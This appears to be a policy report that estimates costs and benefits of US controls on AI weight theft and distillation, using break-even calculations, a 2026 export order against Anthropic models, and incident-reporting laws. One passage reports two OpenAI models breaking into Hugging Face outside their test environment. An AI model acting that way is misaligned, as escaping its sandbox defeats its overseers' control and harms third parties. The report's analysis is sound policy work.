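In the next table, an access rule is a rule about who may use a model, such as a requirement to check customers' identities. The entries are judgments about how each control works, not measured effects.

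| Route | Export licence | Security requirement | Access rule | Criminal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider copies files | Slight, by keeping some foreign staff from the file | Strong | None | Some |
| Intruder copies files | Slight, by reducing copies abroad | Strong, except against top-priority state operations | None | Little if the thief is abroad |
| Employee changes jobs | Slight | Slight | None | Only if the employee takes secrets |
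| Recipient passes on a copy | Strong if the recipient is foreign | Only if it binds the recipient | None | Some |
| Customer distils answers | Only if remote use counts as an export | None | Main tool, though false accounts weaken it | Unsettled |
| Owner publishes the weights | Only if the rule covers publication | None | None | None |

The evidence on export licences comes from other technologies, mainly chips. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* concludes that the West's Cold War export controls delayed their targets without stopping them from getting the technology, and expects the same of controls on AI chips. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the gap between American and Chinese AI narrowed during three years of chip restrictions. The gap might have narrowed faster without the restrictions, so this does not show that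 they failed.

Smuggling is a bigger problem for the comparison. Lohn reports that Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of controlled chips, and weights are far easier to move than chips. Chip controls may still reduce what a thief gains from stolen weights, even though they don't prevent theft.

**Security requirements.** Nobody has published a before-and-after measurement of how security requirements affect theft of AI weights. Lohn notes that most major past intrusions exploited simple lapses, such as default passwords, unencrypted data and logins without multi-factor authentication. A rule against those lapses would probably stop many ordinary intruders. He also found few specific requirements in existing law, with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act making only general demands for cyber defence and incident reports.

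Requiring companies to disclose breaches may improve security indirectly. In Basu Choudhary and Searle's model of a company and a law-enforcement agency, whether the company pays for high security can depend on whether breaches become public. Basu Choudhary and Searle also cite evidence that disclosure laws reduced the harm from breach-related crime, though that research concerned customers' data. A disclosure rule would also let analysts count a larger share of thefts.

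**Access rules.** Anthropic already barred customers in China when, it says, laboratories there used false accounts to gain access. A rule alone therefore prevents little theft, though without it the accounts would probably have been cheaper and more numerous. Fedasiuk argues that nobody could enforce a ban on distillation itself, because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. Fedasiuk would sanction the fraud instead, and expects that stopping these distillation campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not halt it.

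**Criminal penalties.** These deter people who expect to be caught. If 5% of insider thefts come to light, half of those end in conviction, and the sentence is about a year, as in Ding's case, then the expected punishment is:

5% × 50% × 364 days ≈ 9 days

A conviction also ends careers, so the real deterrent is larger. But an intruder working for a foreign government may face no punishment. More prosecution of hackers can also backfire slightly by leading companies to spend less on protecting themselves, as in a model by Png and colleagues (2006) that Basu Choudhary and Searle describe.

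### Thieves who change routes, and weights that anyone can download

A control prevents less than its own route suggests if thieves switch to another. Lohn's testimony gives good reason to expect this from China, which he thinks treats hacking as one tool among many, alongside buying data, recruiting researchers and distilling models. A laboratory that cannot get the weights may hire the engineer who trained them. Roughly:

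net thefts prevented = thefts the control stops × (1 − share that succeed by another route)

If 40% of the 0.15 thefts in the earlier example succeed another way, the control prevents a net 0.09 thefts a year, or one in about 11 years. The percentage depends on the asset. It might be low for weights, because distillation gives a rival only part of what the file would, and high for a training technique that three people remember, because each could take it to a new job.

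Thieves can also switch targets. If one laboratory reaches level 4 while four others stay at level 2, a state that wants any good American model will try the other four. The safer laboratory benefits, but the country may gain almost nothing. This is an argument for a rule that covers every leading developer over leaving security to each company.

These controls are useful only until the developer publishes the model's weights, because published weights leave nothing to steal. A thief also gains little from stealing a model once a rival has released an equally good open one. An analyst should therefore count prevented thefts only for models that are still better than the free ones, and should heavily discount a theft prevented a few weeks before a free equivalent appears.

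### What a security rule costs

The main costs of security requirements are staff, equipment and slower research. If 400 researchers each cost $1 million a year in salary and computing, and tighter controls on copying weights waste 2% of their time, the lost time costs $8 million a year. Waiting for approvals could cost far more if it holds up an experiment that a whole team depends on.

Fixed costs take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $20 million security programme would use 4% of revenue at a company with $500 million in sales, but about 0.03% at one with $65 billion. Lohn recommends federal rules that follow SB 53 in using computing budgets and a $500 million revenue threshold, so that the companies covered can afford to comply. However, such a threshold could exclude a small company that holds a copy of a large company's weights, as Mistral's customer did.

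### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

Export controls can cost much more because they restrict sales. The best test so far is the Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic, which took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on June 12. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and returned on July 1.

**Lost sales** were probably modest. Subscribers could use Fable at no extra charge until June 22, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, so Anthropic lost no extra fees from them for about half the outage. Customers who paid by use could switch to Anthropic's Opus models, which cost half as much per word of output.

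Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or about $2.4 billion in an average 19 days. Nobody outside the company knows what share the two models would have earned. If it was 10%, or $240 million, and four-fifths of that usage moved to Opus at half price while the rest went to competitors, the loss was:

$240 million × (80% × 50% + 20%) ≈ $145 million

That is just over 1% of the quarter's revenue. The lost profit would be smaller, because Anthropic was short of computing power and could use the idle chips to serve other customers.

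The published accounts can't confirm or refute an amount this small. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The June order could have had a delayed effect, since customers who decided in June to leave might have left in August, but the outage fell almost entirely in the second quarter, when growth was fastest. Nolan also reports that price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, calls the reason for the slowdown the biggest open question about the company's finances.

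The warning about "material revenue losses" in Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing refers to events in February, when the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. On the June order, the company warns of significant reputational harm from similar actions in future, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

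**Compliance.** The order also created work for Anthropic's customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a company might have to control access wherever it had built such a model into its own tools, and that use by its foreign employees could count as an export. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* says there is no public evidence that Anthropic has built a nationality check, so another sudden order might again shut out everyone. A rule announced six months ahead would probably cost much less.

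The ban locked fewer of the laboratories' own engineers out of their best models than Graylin and Rosenwasser argue. They say it shut out most of them, because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, but many of those engineers are American citizens or permanent residents, whom the deemed-export rule does not cover. If a laboratory has 1,000 engineers, 700 of them foreign-born, and half of those 700 are citizens or permanent residents, the ban would shut out 350. If the model let each of them do 20% more work, the laboratory would lose 840 days of work over 12 working days without it. Over a full year the loss would be about 20 times as large, and some of those engineers might leave for laboratories abroad.

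**Delayed research and releases.** Fortune (2026) suggested during the outage that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, after a preview that the government required. The release was somewhat delayed, but the June order may not have been the cause.

Graylin and Rosenwasser think the lasting harm will be lost trust. They point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model the next day and marketed it as offering access without borders, and that a Japanese laboratory advertised a model free of export-control risk. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* (2026) reports similar worries in Britain about depending on American technology.

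These signs of concern don't measure lost business. Z.ai could have written its advertisement overnight, but it must have trained the model before the order. Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. But that comparison starts before the order, and price alone could explain much of the rise. To isolate the effect of the order, an analyst would need to compare how much foreign and American customers spent with Anthropic before and after June 12.

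### Were the costs short-lived?

According to Fortune (2026), the Commerce Department defended the order after two weeks, saying it had protected national security while keeping America in the lead. Defenders of the order can point out that the models were back within three weeks and that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to more than $65 billion in July. They can also cite the safeguard Anthropic added before Fable's return, which blocked the reported way around the model's restrictions more than 99% of the time.

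Forecasts from the time mostly support them. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compared predictions from before and after the order. Its central forecast for annualised revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. Its estimated chance of a stock-market listing by then fell from about 88% to 78%, and the low end of its range for the company's market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. When the order ended, the low end recovered to about $720 billion. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about four weeks earlier than the forecast made during the ban. These are one forecaster's predictions, so they indicate how serious the order looked rather than its actual cost.

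FutureSearch expected some of the damage to last, because investors now know that the government can switch off the company's best product. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, likewise calls the settlement a fragile truce. Users were also still affected after Fable returned. It sent some cybersecurity questions and routine coding tasks to a weaker model, and some users complained that it refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

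The defenders are probably right about direct sales, but it is too early to tell whether they are right about trust, because a foreign bank or ministry may take a year or more to change suppliers.

The order probably prevented almost no theft. It left Anthropic's storage of the weights unchanged but cut off distillation of Fable for 19 days. Press reports mentioned suspected distillation by Chinese laboratories as one reason for the order. But officials accused Moonshot of copying Fable within three weeks of the model's return, so if they are right, the pause at most delayed the copying.

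An analyst also can't get the cost of a permanent rule by multiplying the June figures, because most customers will wait 19 days for a better model but few will wait a year. If a company earns 40% of its revenue abroad and a permanent licence requirement drives away a quarter of those customers, the company loses 10% of its revenue every year. On annual revenue of $65 billion, that is $6.5 billion, about 45 times the estimate for June.

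## Combine the estimates and test the decision

To decide on a control, an analyst has to compare the losses it would prevent with its cost. The analyst can start from a national total of losses and narrow it down to those from thefts the control would stop, or start from a single asset and calculate how much harm one theft would have to do for the control to be worth its cost.

### Starting from a national total

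The first calculation multiplies the total by three shares:

yearly benefit = national total × share that concerns AI × share through the controlled route × share the control would stop

The totals in the table are published estimates of trade-secret theft, one based on shoplifting and the other on crimes such as corruption and drug dealing. The three shares are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

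| Input | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| National total per year | $2 billion | $540 billion | 270 |
| Share that concerns AI (illustrative) | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| Share through the controlled route (illustrative) | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| Share the control would stop (illustrative) | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Yearly benefit | $0.1 million | $13.5 billion | 135,000 |

The two extremes are:

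$2 billion × 1% × 5% × 10% = $100,000

$540 billion × 10% × 50% × 50% = $13.5 billion

If the control costs $500 million a year, also an illustrative figure, its estimated savings range from 1/5,000 of its cost to 27 times its cost. Using the middle of each range doesn't settle the decision, because the result depends on the type of average. Ordinary averages give a benefit of $1.2 billion, more than twice the cost. Geometric averages, which suit ranges this wide, give $37 million, less than a tenth of the cost.

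Agreeing on the total would not be enough to decide on the control either, because with a total of $180 billion the benefit still ranges from $9 million to $4.5 billion. With the $2 billion total, the benefit is at most $50 million even with every share at its highest. That is a clear case for rejecting the control, but it depends on an analogy with shoplifting.

A more basic problem with the AI share is that the $540 billion was estimated by analogy, so it contains no identifiable AI thefts to separate out. Taking 5% of it gives a dollar figure that doesn't correspond to any particular set of events.

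### Starting from the asset

The second calculation needs no national total. It divides the control's cost by the reduction in risk:

break-even harm = yearly cost / reduction in the yearly chance of theft

Suppose a control costs $500 million a year across the leading laboratories and cuts the yearly chance that someone steals a leading model's weights from 10% to 5%. All three numbers are illustrative. Then:

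$500 million / (0.10 − 0.05) = $10 billion

The control is worth its cost if one theft would do more than $10 billion of harm, counting both the nation's economic loss and the harm to security. If the control only cuts the chance of theft to 9%, the break-even harm rises to $50 billion. Where several thefts a year are likely, the analyst should use the expected number of thefts instead of the chance of a single theft.

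The $10 billion is ten times the $1 billion that the hypothetical laboratory spent on its model. The laboratory's lost profit is unlikely to come close to $10 billion, so the case for this control depends mostly on harm to other people.

To see which input matters most, it helps to split the reduction in risk into two parts:

break-even harm = yearly cost / (chance of theft without the control × share of thefts stopped)

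The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at $500 million, 10% and 50%. The ranges are illustrative.

| Input varied | Range | Break-even harm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $250 million to $1 billion | $5 billion to $20 billion | 4-fold |
| Share of thefts stopped | 90% to 10% | $5.6 billion to $50 billion | 9-fold |
| Chance of theft without the control | 40% to 2% | $2.5 billion to $50 billion | 20-fold |

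The chance of theft changes the break-even harm most, but only because its range is the widest. Few thefts are public, and nobody knows the detection rate. Halving the chance of theft has the same effect as halving the share of thefts stopped or doubling the cost. The break-even harm is about $700 million with all three inputs at their most favourable and $500 billion with all three at their least favourable.

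When the government chooses between controls, the share of thefts each one stops may matter more than the chance of theft without any control. That chance is the same whichever control the government picks, but one control might stop 90% of thefts and another almost none.

Small errors in the estimated risk reduction matter most for weak controls. If a control is expected to cut the chance of theft from 10% to 9% but cuts it only to 9.5%, the break-even harm doubles to $100 billion. For the stronger control, the same half-point error raises the break-even harm only from $10 billion to about $11 billion.

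### An old checkpoint and an unreleased model

The break-even harm is only a threshold, so the analyst still has to compare it with the harm a particular theft would cause. In the next table, the same $500 million control protects either a two-year-old checkpoint or an unreleased model. The unreleased model is more likely to be stolen because it is more attractive to thieves. The control stops 30% of thefts of the unreleased model, compared with 50% for the checkpoint, because more of the thieves work for capable states. These numbers are also illustrative.

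| | Obsolete checkpoint | Unreleased frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft without the control | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of theft with the control | 5% | 14% |
| Break-even harm | $10 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Commercial value at risk, at most | $28 million | $400 million |
| Other harm needed to break even | $9.97 billion | $7.9 billion |

The decisions differ even though the break-even figures are similar. Replacing a $1 billion model after two years of progress would cost $28 million, and the control would save at most 5% of that, or $1.4 million a year. Other harm is unlikely to make up the difference, because a thief who wants an equally capable model can probably download one. It may still be worth keeping the old file on a server the company already guards, but not building a new facility for it.

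For the unreleased model, $7.9 billion of other harm is at least conceivable. A 10% chance that the theft leads to cyberattacks costing $79 billion would give an expected loss of about that size, as would a 50% chance of attacks costing about $16 billion. The analyst should count only attacks that the thief could not have carried out with its own model or a free one. If the theft puts the thief nine months ahead, the analyst should count roughly nine months of attacks.

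A rule that covers every model trained with more than a fixed amount of compute would treat the two files the same way. The Diffusion Rule's rising threshold avoided some of this waste.

### How American regulators use break-even analysis

American agencies use the same arithmetic when they cannot put a value on a rule's benefits. Their instructions are in Circular A-4, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The September 2003 version is in force. The Biden administration replaced it in November 2023, but an executive order, the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), told the budget office to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one.

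The 2023 version had lowered the rate at which agencies discount future benefits, among other changes, according to The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025). The lower rate makes little difference to a rule on model weights, which lose most of their value within two years, though it makes a large difference to a climate rule whose benefits arrive over a century.

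Break-even analysis under the circular asks how small the unmeasured benefits could be before the rule stopped being worthwhile. The Transportation Security Administration, or TSA, answered that question in November 2024 for a proposed cybersecurity rule covering railways, public transport and pipelines. It estimated that the rule would cost $98.22 million a year for freight rail, then divided this by three possible sizes of attack:

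| Harm from one attack | Required cut in yearly risk | Attacks the rule must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 9.8 percentage points | One every 10 years |
| $10 billion | 0.98 points | One every 102 years |
| $20 billion | 0.49 points | One every 204 years |

TSA based its scale of losses on a rail industry estimate that a complete national shutdown could cost more than $2 billion a day. It concluded that the rule's benefits were likely to justify its costs. The table alone cannot establish that, because it does not show how often such attacks would happen or how many the rule would stop. If the rule stopped half of all $1 billion attacks, it would break even if about one such attack would otherwise happen every five years.

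TSA's analysis of an earlier rule on aircraft security had the same gap. The Mercatus Center, a research centre, gave the analysis four out of five for handling uncertainty, because TSA had calculated break-even results for four attack scenarios, but zero out of five for evidence that previous aircraft rules had worked. An agency can evidently do the break-even arithmetic well and still know very little about whether its rule prevents attacks.

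Analysts can fill part of the gap with a model of the threat. RAND did this for a rule on the documents travellers must show at American land borders. It combined break-even analysis with a probabilistic model of terrorism because the available data could not support an ordinary comparison of benefits and costs. A similar analysis of AI security could start from the types of attacker in RAND's scale of security levels.

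*The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations* notes that security rules have largely escaped the analysis that environmental and safety rules receive, partly because their probabilities are so poorly understood. For example, GAO's *Report Under 5 U.S.C. § 801(a)(2)(A) on a Major Rule* gives the cost of the Coast Guard's cybersecurity rule for ports and ships as about $139 million a year, but records that the Coast Guard could not put a value on the benefits.

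A reader can still do a rough test. In the Federal Register (2025), the Coast Guard describes a 2017 attack that directly cost a global shipping company nearly $300 million. To justify its cost, the rule would have to prevent one attack of that size about every two years, or less often if the delays to other businesses cost as much as the Coast Guard suspects.

### A rule on selling data abroad

The closest precedent for controlling AI training data is a December 2024 rule from the Department of Justice (2024). It prohibits or restricts commercial deals that would give six countries, including China and Russia, access to large collections of Americans' sensitive personal data. The department estimated the cost at $459 million a year. It called the national security benefits "difficult to quantify" but expected them to far outweigh the cost.

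The department reasoned in part that $459 million is only 0.3% of the revenue of the data-processing and web-hosting industry. That suggests the industry can afford the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is worth the money. The department also wrote that it would reach the same conclusion even if it could estimate the rule's indirect costs. It set no limit on how large those costs could be, so they could hardly have counted against the rule.

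A break-even figure would have been more informative. The department expected the rule to protect well over 100 million people, so the rule would break even at a benefit of less than $4.60 per person per year. Readers can judge whether keeping their health and location records from a foreign intelligence service is worth that much.

The department described commercial access as one way for foreign governments to get the data, and left theft and computer intrusions to other security measures. It did not use the cost of theft to justify the rule. Supporters of a licence for selling AI training data could also treat sales and theft separately.

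### Harms that have no market price

Military and cyber advantages are hard to express in dollars because nobody sells them and the harm from losing them depends on what a rival later does with them. If a stolen model helps a rival navy find submarines, the theft might cause no harm for twenty years and then determine the outcome of a war.

Agencies have faced milder versions of this problem. Sunstein (2024), a legal scholar, discusses a federal rule on rear visibility in cars. In deciding to proceed, the Department of Transportation pointed to values it could not quantify. Many of the victims were very young children, so the usual value of about $9 million per life might be too low. That value also leaves out the lifelong anguish of drivers who had killed their own child.

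Those reasons are persuasive because they are specific enough for a reader to see what the usual figure omits and judge roughly how much it should rise. "National security" is too vague for that. "A rival could search our hospitals' software for flaws five months before the defenders finish" is much better, and people who know hospital software can dispute it.

An analyst can also leave the harm in its own units. If the $500 million control cuts the chance of theft by five percentage points, and each theft would give a rival six months of lead time, it denies the rival an average of 0.3 months a year:

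$500 million / (0.05 × 6 months) ≈ $1.7 billion per month of lead time

Officials could compare the price of delaying a rival through security controls with the price of delaying it in other ways, such as restricting chips, without deciding what a month of delay is worth in dollars. But the months would have to be comparable, because a month's lead while defenders are still fixing a serious flaw matters more than a month's lead in writing advertisements.

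An organisation can rank controls against the same harm without estimating what that harm would cost. Stewart and Mueller, in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, compared measures against a repeat of the September 11 attacks. Extra barriers to protect the cockpit when its door is open would cost $13.5 million a year for all American aircraft. They also considered cutting the air marshal programme by 75% to $300 million, which implies a budget of about $1.2 billion. Whatever such an attack would cost, the barriers would break even if they reduced its likelihood by about one eighty-ninth as much as the marshals would need to.

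The same comparison can expose an expensive part of an AI control. Suppose $20 million of the $500 million pays for basic measures such as encryption and multi-factor login, which cut the chance of theft from 10% to 8%. The other $480 million cuts it from 8% to 5%. The break-even harms are:

- basic measures: $20 million / 0.02 = $1 billion
- everything else: $480 million / 0.03 = $16 billion

If a theft would do $12 billion of harm, the whole package passes, because its break-even harm is $10 billion. But the expensive part fails when tested on its own, so the government would do better to require only the basic measures.

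### When a small chance of disaster seems enough

Many supporters of controls would object that waiting for good numbers is risky, because the data may take years to collect and a company cannot get stolen weights back. They argue that even a small chance of enormous harm justifies acting now.

The arithmetic partly supports people who would adopt controls before the estimates improve. If one theft would do $1 trillion of harm, a control that costs $500 million a year breaks even by cutting the yearly chance of theft by only 0.05 percentage points, which means preventing one theft in 2,000 years. A control that cut the chance by five points would be worth $50 billion a year, so even a few months' delay would cost more than most research could save. Officials also can't always wait for probabilities. Sunstein (2014) describes rules whose benefits and costs both span a wide range, with no way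 to tell how likely each point in the range is. Refusing to act until the range narrows could be a very bad decision.

But this argument rests on what the model can do, not on theft losses. The $1 trillion might come from tests of whether the model can design a pathogen or disable a power grid, and it would be the same if the published cost of trade-secret theft were $2 billion, $540 billion or zero. Anyone making the argument therefore has to defend the claim about capability, including how much more harm the stolen model could do than the models a rival already has. If the claim holds, it applies equally to a copy that the owner sells lawfully, so it may support an export licence better than any theft figure could.

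The argument also needs evidence that the control works, because a control with no effect prevents no loss, even if the estimated loss is $1 trillion. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* notes that posting one guard at one building's door makes a country safer, but only microscopically. It discusses whether the gain is worth the money, and quotes the risk analyst Howard Kunreuther on how much to pay to reduce a probability that is already tiny.

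Large stakes can also count against a control. If a control raised the annual chance of the $1 trillion disaster by 0.05 percentage points, it would do $500 million of expected harm a year on top of its cost. That could happen if the control kept a model from foreign defenders who would have used it to find and fix flaws in shared software. No security test can detect a change of 0.05 points in either direction, so the decision has to rest on evidence about which route the control closes, whether thieves use that route, and who else loses access.

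The cost of waiting also differs between controls. If a theft would do $12 billion of harm, delaying the basic measures for a year loses $240 million of expected benefit and saves $20 million, a net cost of $220 million. Delaying the expensive measures loses $360 million and saves $480 million, so waiting leaves the country $120 million better off. If the harm would be $1 trillion, delaying either set of measures would lose far more than it saves, provided that both cut the risk as much as assumed.

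## Collect the data that are missing

Most inputs to the break-even calculation are guesses because nobody keeps records of the events behind them. An agency or a group of laboratories could start keeping these records within months, and most would cost little compared with the controls they concern.

### A register of thefts and attempts

The yearly chance of theft is the most uncertain input, and a confidential register would narrow it. Each laboratory's security team would fill in the same fields for every theft and every serious attempt:

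| Field | Invented entry | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Final checkpoint of the company's best model | Value of what the thief took |
| Age | Five months since training, two since release | How far that value had already fallen |
| Route | Employee copied it to a personal account | Which control could have stopped it |
| Dates of theft and discovery | March 3 and November 20 | How long thefts stay hidden |
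| How the company found out | Routine review of access logs | Detection rate of each method |
| Evidence of use | None after six months | Taker's gain |

An "attempt" needs a narrow definition, or phishing emails will dominate the register, as they dominated the British survey that Alma Economics relied on. One workable rule is to count an incident as an attempt only if someone got past at least one barrier protecting the asset, for example by logging in with a stolen password.

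The two dates let an analyst correct recent counts. If earlier entries show that companies discover only half of the thefts they will ever find within a year, three known thefts from the past year will probably become six. To estimate the thefts that nobody ever discovers, the register should also hold the results of security tests with dummy files. Twenty attempts at one laboratory give a very wide range for the detection rate, but if five laboratories pooled 200 attempts and caught 40, the rate would probably lie between 15% and 26%. Five known thefts would then suggest a total of 19 to 33, compared with 11 to more than 80 based on the twenty attempts.

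Laboratories have good reasons to refuse to contribute to the register. A leaked entry could frighten customers and investors. A defendant's lawyers could also cite it as evidence that the company had not taken reasonable steps to protect its secrets, and the stolen file might then lose its legal protection. The register would attract spies too, so it should name only the general route of each theft and leave out the technical weakness. Whoever runs it should have no power to punish the companies that report.

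### What reporting laws already collect

New York nearly created part of such a register. The version of the RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 listed theft, misappropriation and inadvertent release of model weights among the incidents that developers might have to report within 72 hours, according to the National Law Review. Amendments then narrowed this to access or theft that "results in death or bodily injury" (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

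California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same limit. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives developers 15 days to report. Under either law, a foreign agency could copy a laboratory's best weights and run them for years, and the laboratory would not have to report the theft unless it led to injury or contributed to a catastrophe.

California's reporting duty also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer, so the theft of one of those models might not be reportable even if someone died as a result.

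The two states' forms have the same four fields, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The stolen asset's age, the route of the theft and any evidence that the asset was used will appear only if the company mentions them in the description. According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain California's reports through records requests, and officials may black out trade secrets even in the copies they send to lawmakers. California will publish a yearly summary without names from 2027, but it may cover few thefts.

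European reports should be more useful. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must tell its AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A theft of weights would probably qualify even if no one was hurt. But the code is voluntary, as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* explains. The AI Office gained power to enforce the underlying law on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

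Even with a duty to report, officials may not be the first to hear of an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while operating outside their test environment. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

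### What laboratories know about distillation

Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all published information about distillation by Chinese companies that they detected on their own services. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from the think tank IAPS, reports that laboratories also share technical signs of distillation with one another, but only ad hoc. It proposes a permanent framework with confidential channels, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

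Sharing lists of campaigns would prevent double counting. If three companies each list ten campaigns, and five are on all three lists while the rest are on only one, the total is 20, not 30.

In a follow-up memo, IAPS warns that antitrust and privacy law may keep companies from cooperating, and that H.R. 8283 does not address this. The antitrust worry is reasonable because these companies compete for the same customers. Sharing suspicious network addresses serves as a security warning, but sharing the names of large customers and how much they buy could help the companies divide up the market. An independent body could reduce the risk by collecting each company's records and returning only matches and totals. It would still need a lawful way to handle ordinary users' personal data.

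The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) would require officials to count attempted extraction attacks over the previous two calendar years and assess the consequences of the successful ones. They would also have to examine the strengths and weaknesses of detection methods, which could produce the first official estimate of a detection rate.

The count would miss stolen weights, because the bill defines an attack as extracting capabilities by querying a model. The bill also doesn't define what counts as a single attack. From Anthropic's announcement, officials could count three attacks if they go by laboratory, or 24,000 if they go by fraudulent account. IAPS says 20,000 of those accounts belonged to a single proxy network. The best unit is probably the campaign, with accounts and exchanges listed under each one.

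Companies could decline to take part, so the count would cover only what participating companies detect. Officials would update their report yearly for three years, while IAPS wants at least yearly updates for five. Even yearly updates are slow for a figure on economic harm, because the cost of replacing a model may fall sixfold between reports.

### Value each asset before anyone steals it

A developer asked for a valuation after a theft already knows whether a high or a low figure would help. An inventory avoids this by recording the figure in advance. For each important checkpoint or dataset, the finance department would record:

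- the replacement cost, split into the final training run, failed runs, research and data;
- the expected useful life, meaning the months until an equally good asset is free or cheap;
- the planned release date, if there is one;
- who holds copies.

Suppose a developer records a replacement cost of $400 million and someone steals the weights nine months later, when sixfold yearly progress has cut that cost to about $104 million. A court or an agency could use the record to question a claim of $1 billion. Analysts could also use the inventory to check developers' forecasts. If developers expect their models to stay valuable for 12 months on average, but free equivalents keep appearing after eight, an analyst can shorten the next forecast by a third.

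Developers would resist because costs and release plans are themselves secret, and because a low entry in the inventory might weaken a later lawsuit. But a company can keep the inventory private and give an outside auditor only its hash, a short code computed from the document that changes if anyone edits a single figure. After a theft, the company shows the auditor the document, and the auditor checks that it still produces the same code.

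Sale prices provide a partial check on these valuations, and China has begun to collect them. Since October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry has required exporters of 23 listed AI technologies to register before transferring them abroad (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理*, 2026). Exporters must state the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the export. Dagher describes American companies selling training data to Chinese laboratories, and an American form with the same entries would record the prices of those sales.

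The expected value of an export is a contract price, which can differ greatly from what the asset would cost to replace. A company that licenses a model to its own subsidiary can enter almost any amount. The registrations will also omit thefts. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is covered, as the ministry explains in Yicai's *对拟增列的技术实施出口前登记管理的主要考虑和具体要求是什么？* (2026).

Insurers' records are less likely to overstate losses, because insurers employ people to challenge inflated claims. But cyber policies usually pay for investigators, lawyers and lost business, and often exclude the value of the policyholder's own stolen secrets. Claims data are therefore better evidence of how well security measures work than of what stolen secrets were worth. An insurer knows which customers required multi-factor login and which later made claims, but it would have to allow for careful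 companies being more likely to adopt such measures.

### Train the same model with and without another's answers

An experiment on distillation can be far smaller than the direct test that CNAS priced at hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers would take one partly trained open model and continue training copies of it on 20 billion tokens each:

- the first copy gets only ordinary text;
- the second gets 16 billion tokens of ordinary text and 4 billion of answers from the best open-weight model;
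- the third gets the same ordinary text as the second and 4 billion tokens of answers from a closed model.

They would then test all three copies on private questions and keep training the first on ordinary text until it matched the third. If that took four times as much computing, the closed model's answers had cut the computing needed by a factor of four.

The second copy matters because a laboratory that loses access to Claude can still distil an open-weight model. If the open-weight model's answers already give a threefold saving and the closed model's give a fourfold one, the closed model adds only a factor of 4/3. By the earlier conversion, a fourfold saving is worth about nine months of waiting and a factor of 4/3 about two, so a successful ban on distilling closed models would delay the laboratory by about two months.

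Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so one run with a model of 30 billion weights needs:

6 × 30 billion × 20 billion = 3.6 × 10^21 operations

That costs about $5,000 at the chip speed and rental price used earlier. IAPS notes that a teacher's answers can interact unpredictably with a student's earlier training, so researchers should use several starting models and repeat each run. With three starting models and five repeats, the experiment needs 45 runs, 15 of them on ordinary text. If those 15 take four times as long, the computing costs about $450,000. The closed model's answers add $60,000 at the invented price of $15 per million tokens. With $1 million for staff and testing, the total is about $1.5 million.

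The experiment's main limit is model size, because a saving measured at 30 billion weights may not hold for a model 30 times larger. Running it at three sizes would show whether the saving grows or shrinks with size, though extending the trend to the largest models would still be a guess. The experiment also omits the long stage of trial-and-error training that leading laboratories add, where distillation may help much less. The result will go out of date, so someone should repeat the experiment with each generation of models.

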